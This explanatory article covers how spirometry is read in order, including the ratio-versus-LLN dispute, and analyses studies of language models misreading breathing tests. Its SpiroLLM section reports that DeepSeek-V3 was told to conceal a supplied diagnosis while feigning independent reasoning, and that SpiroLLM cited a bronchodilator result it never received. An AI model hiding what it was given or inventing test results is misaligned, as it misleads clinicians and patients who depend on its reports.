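# Why language models misapply ordered diagnostic rules: the case of spirometry and the lower limit of normal

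## How is a breathing test read, and why does the order of the steps matter?

In spirometry, a person fills the lungs and then blows out as hard and as long as possible while a device records volume and flow. Doctors use the test to find out whether air leaves the lungs too slowly, as it does in asthma and in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting disease of the airways and air sacs that smoking and polluted air often cause. The test can also give a first hint that the lungs hold too little air. The Global Initiative for Chronic Obstructive Lung Disease (GOLD, 2026), an international body that writes guidance on COPD, reports that the disease affects about 480 million people and kills 3.7 million a year.

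Readers have to interpret the numbers in a spirometry report in order. They start with one ratio, because its value determines what the other numbers mean. This makes spirometry a good example of an ordered diagnostic rule, a rule whose steps have a fixed priority.

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use it to answer questions and write reports. It builds an answer piece by piece from patterns in that text, which doesn't guarantee that it will follow the steps of a written procedure in order. The spirometry rule drew attention as an example of this problem after Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, misread a breathing test.

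### Two volumes and a ratio

FEV1 is the volume of air a person blows out in the first second of a forced breath. FVC, the forced vital capacity, is the total volume blown out. The FEV1/FVC ratio is the share of that total that comes out in the first second. Someone who blows out 4.0 L in total, 3.2 L of it in the first second, has a ratio of 0.80. Most devices also print many other values. In *Pulmonary Function Tests*, a review for doctors outside the specialty, Ora, Giorgino and colleagues (2024) judge none of these important or reproducible enough for a first reading.

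Narrow airways and small lungs affect these numbers differently. When the airways are narrow, air leaves slowly, so FEV1 drops much further than FVC and the ratio falls. Specialists call this an obstructive pattern. When the lungs are small or stiff, or the chest muscles are weak, there is less air to blow out, but it leaves at a normal pace. FEV1 and FVC shrink together, and the ratio stays the same or rises a little. This is a restrictive pattern, and a person with both problems has a mixed one.

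So a low FEV1 has two different explanations, and FEV1 alone cannot separate them. Suppose a hypothetical patient, A, has an FEV1 of 2.10 L and an FVC of 2.60 L. Both are low for A, as the limits below will show. The ratio is 2.10/2.60, or 0.81, which is healthy, because A gets most of a small breath out in the first second. If A had the same FEV1 but blew out 3.60 L in all, the ratio would be 0.58, and A would have clear obstruction. On the question of obstruction, we can call FEV1 a secondary indicator, meaning a value that bears on severity or context but does not decide the question.

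### Where the limits come from

Whether 2.10 L is low depends on the person. Taller people have bigger lungs, men on average have bigger lungs than women, and lungs lose volume and elasticity with age. A laboratory therefore compares each result with a predicted value, which a reference equation gives for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Specialists now recommend equations from the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international group that in 2012 fitted them to measurements from more than 97,000 people aged 3 to 95, as Ora and colleagues recount.

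Each equation delivers three quantities for a given person. M is the median, the value that half of healthy people like this one exceed, and it serves as the predicted value. S is the spread of healthy people around that median, as a fraction of it. L corrects for skew: at L = 1 the healthy values form a symmetrical bell curve, and other values of L describe a curve with one tail longer than the other. From these a z-score follows, the number of standard deviations between a person's result and the predicted value:

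z = ((measured / M)^L − 1) / (L·S)

In a bell curve, 5% of people lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle. Setting z to −1.645 and solving for the measured value gives the lower limit of normal (LLN), the value below which only 5% of healthy people of the same age, sex and height fall:

LLN = M(1 − 1.645·L·S)^(1/L)

Suppose M is 0.79, S is 0.077 and L is 1 for A's ratio. The limit is then 0.79 × (1 − 0.127), or 0.69. If L were 2, as for a curve with a longer lower tail, the limit would fall to 0.68. A's ratio of 0.81 is slightly above the median.

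Older reports, and many current ones, instead give percent predicted, which is the measured value as a percentage of M. A's FEV1 is 74% predicted and A's FVC is 72%. Percent predicted is easy to grasp but ignores S. If L is 1, a result of 80% predicted has a z-score of −1.67 when S is 0.12, just below the limit, and −1.11 when S is 0.18, well above it. S does vary in this way, mostly with age, so a fixed 80% cut-off is stricter for some people than for others.

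The LLN is set so that one healthy person in twenty falls below it. Ora and colleagues stress that it marks what one can expect among healthy people, not the point where disease begins. A reader who checks FEV1, FVC and the ratio together and treats any low value as abnormal will wrongly flag more than one healthy person in twenty, which is one reason to read them in order. The limit also depends on the reference population. GLI's newer equations, GLI Global, no longer adjust for race. Gerard Criner, a lung specialist on GOLD's science committee, expects this change to produce more abnormal results among Black patients and fewer among White patients, according to CHEST Physician's *Updated GOLD report includes significant clinical implications for COPD management*.

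### The steps in order

The European Respiratory Society (ERS) and the American Thoracic Society (ATS) are the professional bodies behind most laboratory practice. Their *ERS/ATS technical standard on interpretive strategies for routine lung function tests* (2022) sets out how to read the numbers from a breathing test and updates their joint recommendations from 2005.

Before comparing any results, the reader checks that the test is technically usable. Ora and colleagues ask for at least three acceptable blows that agree with one another, though two can sometimes do. They also ask the reader to check the person's recorded measurements, since a wrong height shifts every limit. GOLD's *One blow is enough to exclude COPD* (2024) specifies a pause of less than a second between breathing in and blowing out, and a recording that continues until the volume stops rising, which can take more than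 15 seconds in severe disease. Stopping early makes the FVC too small, which inflates the ratio and can hide real obstruction, so a poor test may not rule it out.

Once the test is judged usable, the reader compares the FEV1/FVC ratio with its LLN. A ratio below the limit means an obstructive pattern, even if the FEV1 is normal. A ratio at or above the limit means the test has not found obstruction, and a low volume read at a later step does not change that. Patient A's ratio is 0.81 and the limit is 0.69, so A has no obstructive pattern. Ora and colleagues note that disease of the smallest airways can coexist with a normal ratio. Other tests may detect it, but rereading the FEV1 will not.

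The reader checks FVC next, because interpreting it requires knowing whether the ratio is low. If the ratio and FVC are both normal, the pattern is normal. If the ratio is normal but FVC is below its LLN, the lungs may be too small, and the reader suspects restriction. If the ratio is low and FVC is normal, the patient has obstruction without any sign of restriction. If both are low, the patient may have small lungs as well as obstruction, or the obstruction alone may explain the low FVC, since narrow airways can trap air that the patient can't exhale before the breath ends, which lowers FVC even though the lungs are full.

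A's FVC of 2.60 L is below its limit of 2.80 L, and A's FEV1 of 2.10 L is below its limit of 2.20 L. Ora and colleagues call the combination of a normal ratio and a low FVC "preserved ratio impaired spirometry", or PRISm. GOLD and much of the research literature use the same name for a slightly different finding, a ratio of at least 0.70 with an FEV1 under 80% predicted. A meets both definitions. Ora and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight studies that linked PRISm to higher mortality.

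Spirometry can't confirm restriction, because a spirometer records only the air that leaves the lungs and some air always stays behind. The laboratory has to measure total lung capacity (TLC), which is all the air in the lungs after a full breath in, using a sealed booth or helium dilution. A TLC below its LLN confirms restriction. No TLC result would make A obstructed, but a normal one would mean that A has a non-specific pattern, which *Non specific pattern of lung function in a respiratory physiology unit* defines as a low FEV1 and a low FVC with a normal ratio and a normal TLC.

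The standard lets the reader skip measuring lung volumes when FVC is normal, but the evidence for doing so has weakened. It came from a 1999 study of fewer than 2,000 tests, all of White patients, in which 97.6% of people with a normal FVC had no restriction. Moffett, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *A Normal Forced Vital Capacity Does Not Reliably or Equitably Exclude Restriction*, repeated the calculation with 85,990 patients and the race-neutral GLI equations and got 80.5%. The figure was 85.9% for White patients, 65.2% for Black patients, and under half for people whose FVC was just above the limit. Restoring 97.6% would require raising the FVC cut-off from a z-score of −1.645 to −0.083, which in their two hospital systems would have sent 72.6% of patients for lung volumes instead of 29.9%. These were patients whose doctors had already ordered lung volumes, and about 35% of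 them had restriction, so a normal FVC probably rules out restriction more reliably among people at lower risk. Still, this inference is much less reliable than the step about the ratio, so it is not a mistake for a human or a machine to hesitate over it.

Severity is graded last, and this is the only step based mainly on FEV1. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applies the ERS/ATS scheme, in which an FEV1 z-score between −1.645 and −2.5 is mild, one between −2.5 and −4.0 is moderate, and anything lower is severe. A's z-score is about −1.9 if L is 1, so A's impairment is mild, but its type still has to be identified. GOLD instead grades COPD by FEV1 percent predicted, with cutoffs at 80%, 50% and 30%, and also does so only after the ratio has shown obstruction.

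Published versions of the rule differ in some cases. When FEV1 is low but the ratio, FVC and TLC are all normal, *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* classifies the result as non-specific, whereas the chart in Ora and colleagues would classify it as normal, because it uses only FVC once the ratio is normal. No published version classifies it as obstruction. The core of the procedure is still explicit enough for an ordinary program to run, as the one in *New software for assessment and interpretation of pulmonary function tests in adults* does.

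### The dispute over 0.70

Many doctors use a fixed cutoff for the ratio instead of the LLN, and call anything below 0.70 obstructed, whatever the person's age. The two rules give the same answer for most people, but they disagree on two more constructed patients. B is 72 and has a ratio of 0.68, with an LLN of 0.65. C is 28 and has a ratio of 0.72, with an LLN of 0.75.

| Patient | FEV1/FVC ratio | LLN of the ratio | Reading by the LLN | Reading by the fixed ratio |
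|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.69 | no obstruction | no obstruction |
| B, aged 72 | 0.68 | 0.65 | no obstruction | obstruction |
| C, aged 28 | 0.72 | 0.75 | obstruction | no obstruction |

The two cutoffs disagree because of age. Lungs lose elastic recoil over the years, so the ratio falls even in people who stay healthy. A fixed cutoff of 0.70 therefore flags more healthy people as they get older, and it misses young people whose ratio is already low for their age. This is a strong physiological argument for the LLN.

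The fixed ratio is convenient, which matters when so few people get the test (Criner estimates 15% to 20% of those who should). It also needs no reference population, so it does not change when the reference equations do. The LLN counts the decline common in old age as normal, but defenders of the fixed ratio question whether that decline is healthy just because it is common. In people at risk of COPD, the fixed ratio can also identify early disease before the LLN does, according to the studies behind a joint GOLD and GLI statement summarised in *GOLD and GLI end 30-year spirometry threshold debate* (Chipman, 2026). The Lung Health Foundation's *Spirometry Interpretation Guide* (2025), a Canadian flow chart, prints both thresholds in the same box. According to its footnote, the fixed ratio is preferred for finding people at risk of clinically significant COPD, but may miss obstruction in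 the young and overstate it in the old.

One way to compare the two rules is to check them against expert panels' diagnoses of COPD. Ora and colleagues report that, by this standard, the fixed ratio diagnoses too many people, while the LLN diagnoses too few elderly people, especially men. They also report that the LLN is the more accurate rule below the age of 44. Neither rule is better for everyone, and B and C fall roughly where each rule is least reliable.

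In March 2026 GOLD and GLI, which had disagreed for decades, published the joint statement. In *Joint statement from GOLD/GLI regarding the use of spirometry*, Halpin, Stanojevic and colleagues match each threshold to a purpose. The LLN can identify airflow obstruction broadly, across populations. For a patient whose symptoms and history suggest COPD, both bodies now recommend the fixed ratio to confirm the diagnosis. "Neither threshold is intrinsically right or wrong," they write. David Halpin, a member of GOLD's board, went further and told Chipman that the argument is largely irrelevant, because discrepant values nearly always fall within the test's margin of error. B and C are each only 0.02 from 0.70, and a repeat test could move either of them across it.

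GOLD has not changed its position since. Its *Pocket Guide to COPD Diagnosis, Management, and Prevention* (2025), the 2026 edition, requires a ratio below 0.7 after a bronchodilator (a drug that opens the airways) for the diagnosis. The newest report is the 2027 edition, due out on 18 November 2026. *COPD's Old Narrative Is Outdated, GOLD Leaders Say in 2027 Update* (Joszt, 2026) lists the report's changes as new definitions of early and mild COPD, revised sections on CT scans and heart disease, and one altered drug recommendation. It does not list a new threshold. In *Q&A*, Singh (2026), writing as a member of the science committee, describes the report as mostly a refinement of existing guidance.

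Halpin may be right that the dispute matters little at the bedside, but it matters a good deal when marking a language model's answers. A model that calls patient B obstructed may have applied GOLD's rule correctly, and would lose the mark only because the examiner was using the LLN. Patient A, with a ratio of 0.81, is not obstructed under either rule, so a reader who says otherwise has skipped the ratio, misjudged it or given the low FEV1 priority over it.

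### A pattern is not yet a disease

The procedure identifies a pattern, which can have many causes. Obstruction occurs in asthma, COPD and cystic fibrosis. Restriction occurs with scarring of the lung, deformities of the chest wall and diseases that weaken the breathing muscles. Healthy people can also show an obstructive pattern. Ora and colleagues describe people, including athletes, whose lungs have outgrown their airways. Their FEV1 and FVC are both well above average, but their ratio is low, usually without symptoms. Patient C could easily be one of them. Diagnosing C with COPD from the ratio alone could therefore be the error that the joint statement warns of, labelling a healthy young person with a chronic disease.

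Spirometry is necessary but not sufficient to diagnose COPD. GOLD's pocket guide tells doctors to consider the diagnosis in someone with breathlessness, a chronic cough or phlegm, repeated chest infections, or a history of exposure to smoke, dust or fumes, and then to confirm it with the ratio. If B is a breathless former smoker whose ratio is still 0.68 after a bronchodilator, GOLD and GLI would now both confirm COPD, even though that is above B's LLN. If B feels well and has had little exposure, neither would diagnose COPD.

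The bronchodilator matters because obstruction in COPD does not fully reverse, whereas in asthma it often does. In most people the result is the same before and after the drug, but *GOLD Science Committee recommendations for the use of pre- and post-bronchodilator spirometry* (2025) found that cohort studies count up to 36% fewer cases of COPD when they use values measured after the drug. A doctor who relies only on the test before the drug will diagnose COPD in some people whose airways the drug would have opened.

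Ruling out COPD takes less testing than confirming it. Since its 2025 report, GOLD has accepted a single test without a bronchodilator, provided that FEV1, FVC and their ratio are all normal. The volumes must be normal because a bronchodilator sometimes releases trapped air, which raises FVC more than FEV1 and lowers a normal ratio. Patient A has two low volumes, so a single test is not enough. A's doctor would want a second test after a bronchodilator and a measurement of total lung capacity before naming the condition.

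## What went wrong when Llama 3.1 read a breathing test?

Patient A is invented, but a real model has made the same mistake. In *SpiroLLM*, Mei, Long and colleagues (2025) gave one person's breathing test to two language models. They used Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, without any extra training, and SpiroLLM, which they had built to write reports about COPD. The person's FEV1/FVC ratio was above its LLN, so the test had found no obstruction. SpiroLLM's answer was that the person did not have COPD, but Llama's was that they did.

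Llama based its diagnosis on several results that were below their predicted values and never compared the ratio with its LLN. Mei and colleagues stress that Llama had not fabricated anything. They say it failed to follow the order of the diagnostic steps, and they trace this to "shallow association learning". By this they mean, roughly, that a model reaches a diagnosis because certain findings often appear beside it in text, without applying the rule that defines it. SpiroLLM, by contrast, first compared the ratio with the LLN and then pointed to the normal shape of the airflow curve.

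On this account, Llama made two mistakes, though Mei and colleagues treat them as one. It gave priority to the wrong numbers, and it compared them with the wrong cutoff, 100% of the predicted value. Half of all healthy people fall below the predicted value on any given measure, and more than half fall below it on at least one of several. Even the Lung Health Foundation's flow chart, which allows for outdated equipment that can't calculate an LLN, uses 80% of predicted as its fallback cutoff.

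The two mistakes would produce different errors. A model whose only mistake was reading the volumes first would misdiagnose people like A, whose FEV1 and FVC are below their limits, but it would classify most healthy people as normal. A model that treated any value below predicted as a sign of disease would diagnose at least half of the healthy people it saw.

In discussing the case, Mei and colleagues compare the ratio only with its LLN. If the ratio was below 0.70, as patient B's is, Llama's answer would have been consistent with GOLD's threshold.

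### How SpiroLLM works

Specialists look at the curve of a breath as well as the numbers. On a plot of flow against volume, a healthy breath rises steeply to a peak and then falls in a fairly straight line. In obstruction, the falling part sags inwards. A model that receives only text has no access to this shape, so Mei and colleagues added it in stages.

An encoder from DeepSpiro, the same team's earlier COPD detector, turns the recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). One part picks out local patterns in the curve, and another relates each pattern to what comes before and after it. A small two-layer network, the projector, then converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model receives them along with text giving the person's age, sex, height and smoking history, and the spirometry results with their predicted values, limits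 and z-scores.

SpiroLLM's prompt also includes the encoder's estimate of the probability that the person has COPD, which makes it harder to tell how much of the diagnosis comes from reasoning about the ratio.

Mei and colleagues first trained the projector to match curves with written descriptions of their shape. They then fine-tuned the system by training it further on examples of the task. In this second stage they adjusted only the projector and some small sets of added weights, leaving the encoder and the language model's original weights unchanged.

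The recordings came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Having specialists write thousands of example reports about them was not feasible, so Mei and colleagues used other language models. Qwen2.5-VL, which can process images, described each curve. An ordinary program calculated the numbers, and a search tool retrieved relevant passages from GOLD's 2025 report. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, combined all this into a report.

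DeepSeek also received the correct diagnosis. It had to reach that diagnosis in its conclusion and never mention having seen it, while "creating the appearance of independent clinical reasoning". SpiroLLM therefore learned from arguments that DeepSeek had built backwards from the answer. Such an argument can still be sound, as when a report reasons from a ratio of 0.58 to a diagnosis of COPD. DeepSeek also had to flag a report if it found a contradiction or couldn't justify the diagnosis, and its instructions specifically warned against stating that 0.75 is less than 0.70. But learning to write convincing justifications doesn't necessarily teach a model to use them to reach its conclusions.

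### What the scores measure

The main measure of diagnostic accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with COPD gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. DeepSeek produced the scores by reading each report and rating from 0 to 1 how strongly it affirmed COPD. SpiroLLM reached an AUROC of 0.898, and Llama reached 0.769.

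The journal version, Mei, Long and colleagues' *SpiroLLM* (2026), adds more models for comparison. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that generates no text, reached 0.857 from the spirometry numbers and basic facts about the person. With only age, sex and smoking status it reached 0.729, not far below Llama, which was given the whole test. The comparison leaves out the rule itself, which checks the ratio against a threshold and would take one line of code. That would have been the most informative baseline for a system that had supposedly mastered the rule.

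DeepSeek also graded the quality of the reports on six scales from 1 to 5, which Mei and colleagues converted to a range of 0 to 100. These are four of them:

| Quality of the report | Llama 3.1-8B | SpiroLLM without the curve | SpiroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 48.6 | 79.9 | 78.4 |
| Logic and evidence | 49.4 | 83.6 | 81.6 |
| Medical safety | 66.8 | 91.9 | 89.0 |
| Description of the curve | 33.5 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

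Llama's score of 49.4 for logic corresponds to about 3 out of 5, which the grading instructions define as acceptable reasoning with some leaps or unsupported parts. SpiroLLM's 81.6 is a little over 4. DeepSeek graded every report by comparing it with one it wrote itself, and SpiroLLM, unlike Llama, was trained on thousands of DeepSeek's reports. Part of the large gap may therefore reflect SpiroLLM's similarity to the style of reasoning in DeepSeek's reports.

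The middle column is a version of SpiroLLM that Mei and colleagues fine-tuned on the text alone. It scored slightly higher than the full system for logic, so the improvement over Llama must come mostly from fine-tuning rather than the curve. It also scored 86.5 for describing a curve it never received, so a high score on this scale is poor evidence that a model has examined the curve. This version could presumably guess the shape from the numbers, since a low ratio and a sagging curve usually go together.

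The curve did help elsewhere. In the journal version, it raised sensitivity, the share of people with COPD whom the system found, from 77.6% to 81.7%. When Mei and colleagues removed the main spirometry numbers from the prompt, the full system still produced a usable report every time, with an AUROC of 0.869, while the text-only version did so in only 13.4% of cases. They reasonably present this as robustness, but it also means that SpiroLLM can reach a diagnosis without a stated ratio to compare with any threshold. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that the system's advantage comes from having mastered the hierarchy of the diagnostic steps.

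### Did Llama misread more than one test?

One patient, chosen by the makers of a competing system, can't show how often Llama makes this mistake. The 2025 preprint's results for the whole test set give a better clue. Llama had a sensitivity of 98.4% but a specificity of 12.5%, meaning that it diagnosed COPD in seven of every eight people who didn't have it.

Reading FEV1 before the ratio would not cause that many errors by itself, because only about 5% of healthy people have an FEV1 below the LLN. The model could make that many if it treated every value below the predicted one as abnormal, or if it tended to answer yes whenever a question mentioned COPD, even without misreading the numbers. The case study fits the explanation about predicted values better, but it is a single report.

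Even Llama's specificity of 12.5% calls for some caution. The preprint gives SpiroLLM a specificity of 67.0%, but the journal version gives it 99.3%. SpiroLLM's AUROC barely changed, from 0.8980 to 0.8977, and both versions describe the scoring in almost the same words. The journal's table of diagnostic results leaves Llama out, so its 12.5% can't be compared with a later figure. Whatever raised SpiroLLM's specificity might have raised Llama's as well.

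The discrepancy would greatly affect how often a positive report is correct. About 4.6% of the people in the study had COPD before Mei and colleagues balanced the groups. At that rate, about 11% of SpiroLLM's positive reports would be correct if its specificity were 67.0%, and about 85% if it were 99.3%, using the sensitivity that goes with each specificity.

### An easier test than a clinic

Mei and colleagues began with 453,558 participants. They excluded people of non-European descent, invalid recordings, extreme values and people whose repeated measurements disagreed by more than 10%. This left 234,028 people, of whom 10,748 had COPD according to diagnostic codes or their own account. Mei and colleagues kept everyone with COPD and randomly selected the same number of people without it.

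A language model then checked whether each person's diagnosis was consistent with their spirometry, and Mei and colleagues removed 3,080 people because of serious contradictions. Judging from the counts before and after, 2,503 of them had a diagnosis of COPD and 577 did not. This removed 23% of the people diagnosed with COPD and 5% of the others.

There is a decent reason for this check, since medical records contain wrong diagnoses and a model shouldn't lose marks for disagreeing with them. But Mei and colleagues separated the training set from the 1,843-person test set only after the check. The test therefore leaves out many of the people whose diagnosis and spirometry conflict, although doctors still have to assess them.

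Some of them may have resembled patient A, with low volumes, a normal ratio and a diagnosis of COPD from a doctor who gave too much weight to the volumes. Someone like A without that diagnosis should have stayed in the data, unless the model doing the checking made the same mistake as Llama and treated low volumes as evidence that a diagnosis was missing.

### Four patients in full

The preprint's appendix contains SpiroLLM's complete reports on four people and the scores that lung function specialists gave the reports. Each LLN is in brackets.

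| Person | FEV1 in litres | FVC in litres | FEV1/FVC ratio | SpiroLLM's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 52, non-smoker | 3.06 (1.98) | 3.78 (2.48) | 0.81 (0.69) | no COPD |
| Man, 62, history of smoking | 2.72 (2.67) | 4.38 (3.52) | 0.62 (0.65) | COPD |
| Woman, 66, history of smoking | 1.80 (1.73) | 2.78 (2.22) | 0.65 (0.66) | COPD |
| Man, 66, history of smoking | 2.60 (2.27) | 3.87 (3.01) | 0.67 (0.64) | COPD |

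The 62-year-old man has the reverse of patient A's pattern. His FEV1 and FVC are both above their limits, so a reader who started with the volumes might call the test normal. But his ratio is below its limit, with a z-score of −2.01, and he has obstruction under either threshold. The 66-year-old woman has the same pattern by a narrower margin. SpiroLLM got both right. Llama might have done so too, because the man's FEV1 is only 76% of predicted, and a model that diagnoses COPD from values below predicted would happen to be correct here. Detecting that error requires a patient with a normal ratio and low volumes.

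None of the four is such a person, so these cases could not show whether SpiroLLM avoids Llama's error, even though the specialists gave it 4.5 or 5 out of 5 for logic in every case. The case study is the only example that shows the two systems differing on this point.

SpiroLLM did consider the ratio before the other measurements in all four reports, but it compared the ratio with 0.70 each time and never with the LLN. Its training makes this unsurprising, since the guidance that DeepSeek drew on came from GOLD. The choice of threshold changes the answer only for the 66-year-old man. His ratio is above its LLN, with a z-score of −1.26, which Mei and colleagues treat as ruling out obstruction in the case study. Yet both SpiroLLM and the reference report diagnosed him with COPD. That diagnosis is defensible under the joint statement from GOLD and GLI, but it doesn't follow the LLN rule that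 SpiroLLM supposedly learned.

SpiroLLM made a smaller version of Llama's error in the same man's report. It described his FEF25–75, the average flow over the middle half of the breath, as reduced at 73% of predicted, and counted this as further evidence of obstruction. His z-score was −0.81, and about one in five healthy people would have a lower one. SpiroLLM also called FEF25–75 reduced in the other two people it diagnosed, although both values were above their LLNs. Unlike Llama, SpiroLLM had already used the ratio to settle the diagnosis, at least in the order in which it wrote the report.

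SpiroLLM also described every ratio as "post-bronchodilator", a detail that matters for GOLD's diagnosis. The word is not good evidence that anyone took a bronchodilator, because it was in the sample report in DeepSeek's instructions, and Mei and colleagues mention no bronchodilator when they describe the UK Biobank data. If the participants were tested without one, some of SpiroLLM's diagnoses may be wrong by GOLD's rule.

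In the 66-year-old woman's report, SpiroLLM went further and cited the absence of a significant response to a bronchodilator. Judging that response requires measurements from before and after the drug, but SpiroLLM's input held only one set. One of the specialists objected for the same reason to a positive report that described the obstruction as not fully reversible. Mei and colleagues class that wording as a lapse in terminology. A claim about a test result that the model never received is closer to fabrication, which they had ruled out as the cause of Llama's mistake.

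## How often do general-purpose models misread spirometry?

Two studies from October 2026 give a better idea of how common such mistakes are than the Llama case does. They tested larger, newer models on hundreds of real hospital reports, and neither team compared the models with a system of its own.

In *Large language models in spirometry interpretation*, Özkan, Unat and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 500 adult reports from the 7,045 breathing tests that a university hospital in Izmir, Türkiye, carried out in one year. In February 2026 they uploaded each report as an image to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The image showed the measured and predicted values, the LLNs, the z-scores and the curves, but not the spirometry software's automatic interpretation, which they had deleted. To check for obstruction, the models only had to compare the ratio with its printed limit.

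Three lung specialists read the same reports, and their consensus was the reference standard for marking the models' answers. Each model read every report twice, first with only a basic prompt and then with 200 interpreted example cases and written guidance based on the ERS/ATS standard. Özkan and colleagues opened a new chat for every reading so that one patient's report could not influence the answer about another.

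### Correct numbers, wrong patterns

Both models copied every number from the images correctly, so misread digits can't explain their disagreements with the specialists. On the 362 tests that the specialists and both models all considered fit to interpret, GPT-5.2 chose the same pattern as the specialists 72.1% of the time and Gemini 69.9%. Always answering "normal" would have matched the specialists 50.6% of the time. The guidance raised GPT-5.2's agreement to 74.0%, a gain of seven tests, and did not change Gemini's.

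The table gives the share of each pattern that the models identified, before and after the guidance.

| Specialists' reading | Tests | GPT-5.2 before | GPT-5.2 after | Gemini before | Gemini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 183 | 79.8% | 79.8% | 89.1% | 95.6% |
| Obstructive | 110 | 60.0% | 63.6% | 32.7% | 19.1% |
| Restrictive | 58 | 82.8% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 93.1% |
| Mixed | 11 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 36.4% | 27.3% |
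| All | 362 | 72.1% | 74.0% | 69.9% | 69.9% |

Gemini classified the same total number of tests correctly after the guidance, but its results for each pattern changed. It got 12 more normal tests and 4 more restrictive ones right, but 15 fewer obstructive ones and 1 fewer mixed one. Its sensitivity for obstruction, already low, fell to 19.1% (21 of 110 tests). Özkan and colleagues call this the most clinically important weakness they found. They also point out that Gemini's high specificity for the obstructive label, 98.8%, mostly reflects how seldom it used the label. The figures for the mixed pattern are based on only 11 tests, too few for firm conclusions.

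By these numbers, a detailed explanation of the rule with 200 examples barely helped one model and made the other worse. But the numbers count all wrong labels equally, even though the rule has steps.

### Which step went wrong?

A "mixed" label means that both the ratio and FVC are low. If specialists label a test obstructive and a model labels it mixed, the two labels agree on the ratio and differ only on FVC. If the model instead labels the test "restrictive" or "normal", both of which mean the ratio is normal, it differs from the specialists on the ratio, which is supposed to be checked first.

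Özkan and colleagues list each model's answers for the 110 obstructive tests, but they don't separate the two kinds of error. The last column below, added for this report, sums the obstructive and mixed answers to count how often each model recognised obstruction at all.

| Model | Obstructive | Mixed | Restrictive | Normal | Obstruction recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 before guidance | 66 | 20 | 23 | 1 | 86 |
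| GPT-5.2 after guidance | 70 | 12 | 25 | 3 | 82 |
| Gemini before guidance | 36 | 30 | 39 | 5 | 66 |
| Gemini after guidance | 21 | 47 | 35 | 7 | 68 |

Counted this way, the guidance made little difference to how often either model recognised obstruction. GPT-5.2, which had seemed to improve, went from 78% of these tests to 75%, and Gemini, which had seemed to get much worse, went from 60% to 62%. The guidance did make Gemini add a low FVC to its reading far more often, with 17 more "mixed" answers. Özkan and colleagues hypothesise that it led Gemini to give reduced FVC more weight.

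Even on the more generous recount, GPT-5.2 missed obstruction in about a quarter of the tests where the specialists saw it, and Gemini missed it in about two-fifths. In nearly all of these cases, the model answered "restrictive". This error matters more than a false "mixed", because a report that says "mixed" still includes the obstruction.

This mistake also differs from Llama's, which was to diagnose COPD despite a normal ratio. GPT-5.2 and Gemini apparently diagnosed restriction from a low FVC, although the specialists judged the ratio to be low. Both mistakes seem to come from giving a volume more weight than the ratio, but they led to opposite diagnoses.

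Patient A has the restrictive pattern, a normal ratio with a low FVC, so the 58 restrictive tests show how often the newer models make the same error as Llama. We can reconstruct all of Gemini's answers after the guidance from the published totals and percentages. It called 54 of the 58 tests restrictive, 3 normal and 1 obstructive. It reported obstruction in 3 of the 241 tests in which the specialists found none, whereas Llama had diagnosed COPD in seven of every eight people who did not have it.

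GPT-5.2's answers can't be reconstructed as exactly, but the totals show that it reported obstruction in 27 to 37 of the 241 tests before the guidance and in 16 to 26 after it. So the guidance did affect GPT-5.2 at the ratio step. The model reported obstruction less often, which removed more false alarms than correct findings. The sensitivity figure doesn't reflect this change; it rose because GPT-5.2 used the "mixed" label less.

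### Did the specialists follow the rule?

All of these figures depend on the specialists having been right. Özkan and colleagues say the specialists applied the ERS/ATS criteria, but the description of the sample makes it hard to believe that they did so for every test.

Of the 362 tests analysed, the specialists called 121 obstructive or mixed, and some of these very likely had ratios above the LLN. A quarter of the ratios in the whole sample, about 124, had z-scores below −1.12, and fewer than that should fall below the LLN, which is −1.645. For all 121 to be below the LLN, there would have to be almost no tests with z-scores between −1.645 and −1.12, and almost no low ratios among the 138 tests left out of the analysis. Both are very unlikely. If the ratios followed a bell curve with the same quartiles, only about 65 of the 500 would be below the LLN. The real number is probably higher,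 since a hospital sample tends to include some very low ratios, but it would have to be nearly double for all 121 to be below the limit.

Unless the published table contains an error, the specialists seem to have called some tests obstructive when the printed ratio was normal by the LLN. They may have used a cutoff of 0.70, which flags more people than the LLN does in a sample with a median age of 57. That would not explain every case, because only a quarter of the ratios were below 0.714, so some tests called obstructive, though fewer, would still have had ratios above the cutoff. The specialists may also have considered the shape of the curve.

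The FVC results were similar. The average FVC z-score was −1.61, almost at the lower limit of normal, so close to half of the 500 people probably had a low FVC. Even if all 138 excluded tests showed a low FVC, roughly 100 with a low FVC would remain in the analysis. The specialists recorded a restrictive or mixed pattern, the two that involve a low FVC, in only 69. Gemini did so in 153 after the guidance, and GPT-5.2 in 116.

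A specialist may do this for a sensible clinical reason. An experienced reader who sees severe obstruction with a slightly low FVC may attribute the low FVC to trapped air and write "obstructive". A model that compares the printed ratio and FVC with their limits would answer "mixed". Some of Gemini's 47 "mixed" answers may therefore be literal applications of the guidance it had just received, as may some of its 35 "restrictive" answers if the ratio was above its LLN.

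We can't tell how many from averages and quartiles. Someone could easily find out from the reports themselves by having an ordinary program compare each ratio and FVC with its printed limit, then checking the models' answers against the program's. Özkan and colleagues report no such comparison. Specialists and the written rule can agree closely. The program in *New software for assessment and interpretation of pulmonary function tests in adults* gave the same pattern as specialists in 97.8% of 1,819 tests. But without that comparison for the Izmir reports, the recognition rates of 75% and 62% measure agreement with three doctors and are a less certain guide to how well the models followed the rule.

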